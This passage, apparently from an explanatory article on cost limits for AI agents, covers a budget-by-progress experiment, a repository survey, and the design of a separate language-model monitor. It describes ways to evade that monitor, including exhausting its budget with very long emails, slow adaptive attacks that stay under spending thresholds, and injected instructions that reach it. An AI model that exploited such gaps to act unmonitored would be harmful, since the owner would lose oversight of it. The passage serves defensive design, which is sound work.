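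They gave 24 tasks to Mistral Small 4, a small language model, once with this schedule and once with a fixed 10-cent cap.

| | Fixed cap of $0.10 | Budget released by progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped early by the cost limit | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The agent completed far more tasks for a slightly higher average cost. However, the progress schedule also allowed up to 6 cents more per task, and the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, so some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, may come from the larger budget. The main reason to expect checking progress to work better is that a fixed 16-cent cap would let a stuck agent spend the extra money too.

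The order of the tests also affected the results with the fixed cap. The agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that version ran first and 9 of 12 when it ran second, probably because the provider had cached some of the text by then. With progress checks, it completed 11 of 12 in either order. The experiment covered only one model, and the other three limits were off.

For the email agent, the program could look for a matching customer record, a saved draft and a sent reply. An agent stuck retrying a failed login to the mail server would reach none of these milestones, so it would get no extra money. Open-ended research is harder to divide into milestones, because a program can't easily tell whether an hour of reading was useful.

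Few tool programs seem to have limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public code repositories related to MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and found signs of at least one of the four limits in 71 (1.9%). None had all four. The search covered programs that provide tools or carry messages between tools and agents. The researchers argue that the limits belong in the program that runs the agent, which the search didn't cover, so the 1.9% doesn't show how many agents run without limits.

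Slow misuse can stay below all these thresholds. Nine of the 14 priced sessions with an attack that adapted to the agent's reactions cost no more than 10 cents each.

### A monitor needs its own key and budget

Spending alarms can't detect harm done through calls that cost almost nothing, such as one that sends a confidential file to a stranger. Some owners may therefore want a monitor that uses a language model to check what the agent is doing. The monitor also makes paid calls, so it should have its own key and budget. This arrangement is based on reasoning, as neither Zhang and colleagues nor Khan tested it.

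If the email agent and its monitor share a $200 cap, a runaway agent can use up the money for both. The agent can't make more model calls after that, but tools it has already started may keep running, and the monitor can't examine them or help explain what went wrong. A shared key causes a similar problem, because revoking it to stop the agent also shuts down the monitor. With separate keys, the owner can also see at once which program is spending the money.

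Suppose the monitor uses a cheap model at $1 per million tokens and reads about 2,000 tokens for each of the agent's calls, which costs 0.2 cents. If the agent makes 200 calls a day, the monitor costs 40 cents a day, or $12 a month, so a $20 cap leaves some room. The email agent's loop would reach its own $200 cap after 312 calls, and monitoring those calls would cost 62 cents. The monitor should read just the new text each time, because if it reread the whole history at every step, its bill would grow in the same way as the agent's.

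An attacker might still try to exhaust the monitor's budget. A 100,000-token email would cost the monitor 10 cents to read, so 200 of them would use up its $20. By then the agent, at one call per email, would have spent about $80 and could spend another $120 unmonitored. The owner could make this harder by limiting how much of each message the monitor reads and holding longer messages for a person to review.

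When the monitor's budget runs out, the system should fail closed, meaning that the agent stops doing anything that needs checking. The email agent could continue to sort and label messages, but its replies would wait until a person had restored the monitor or approved them individually. The simplest way to build this is to block each such action until the monitor approves it. If the monitor only reads logs afterwards, a separate program has to pause the agent when the checks stop.

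Failing closed lets an attacker delay the company's replies by using up the monitor's budget, but a late email usually does less harm than a leaked file. An alert when the monitor has used half its budget would give the owner time to respond. The monitor could also save money by checking only outgoing messages once its budget runs low.

The monitor should not have permission to raise either cap, because it reads the same emails as the agent and injected instructions can reach it too. The simpler alarms don't have this weakness because they add up costs without using a language model. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, checking all four limits typically took 4.4 millionths of a second. Those checks would continue to work after both the agent and its monitor had reached their caps.
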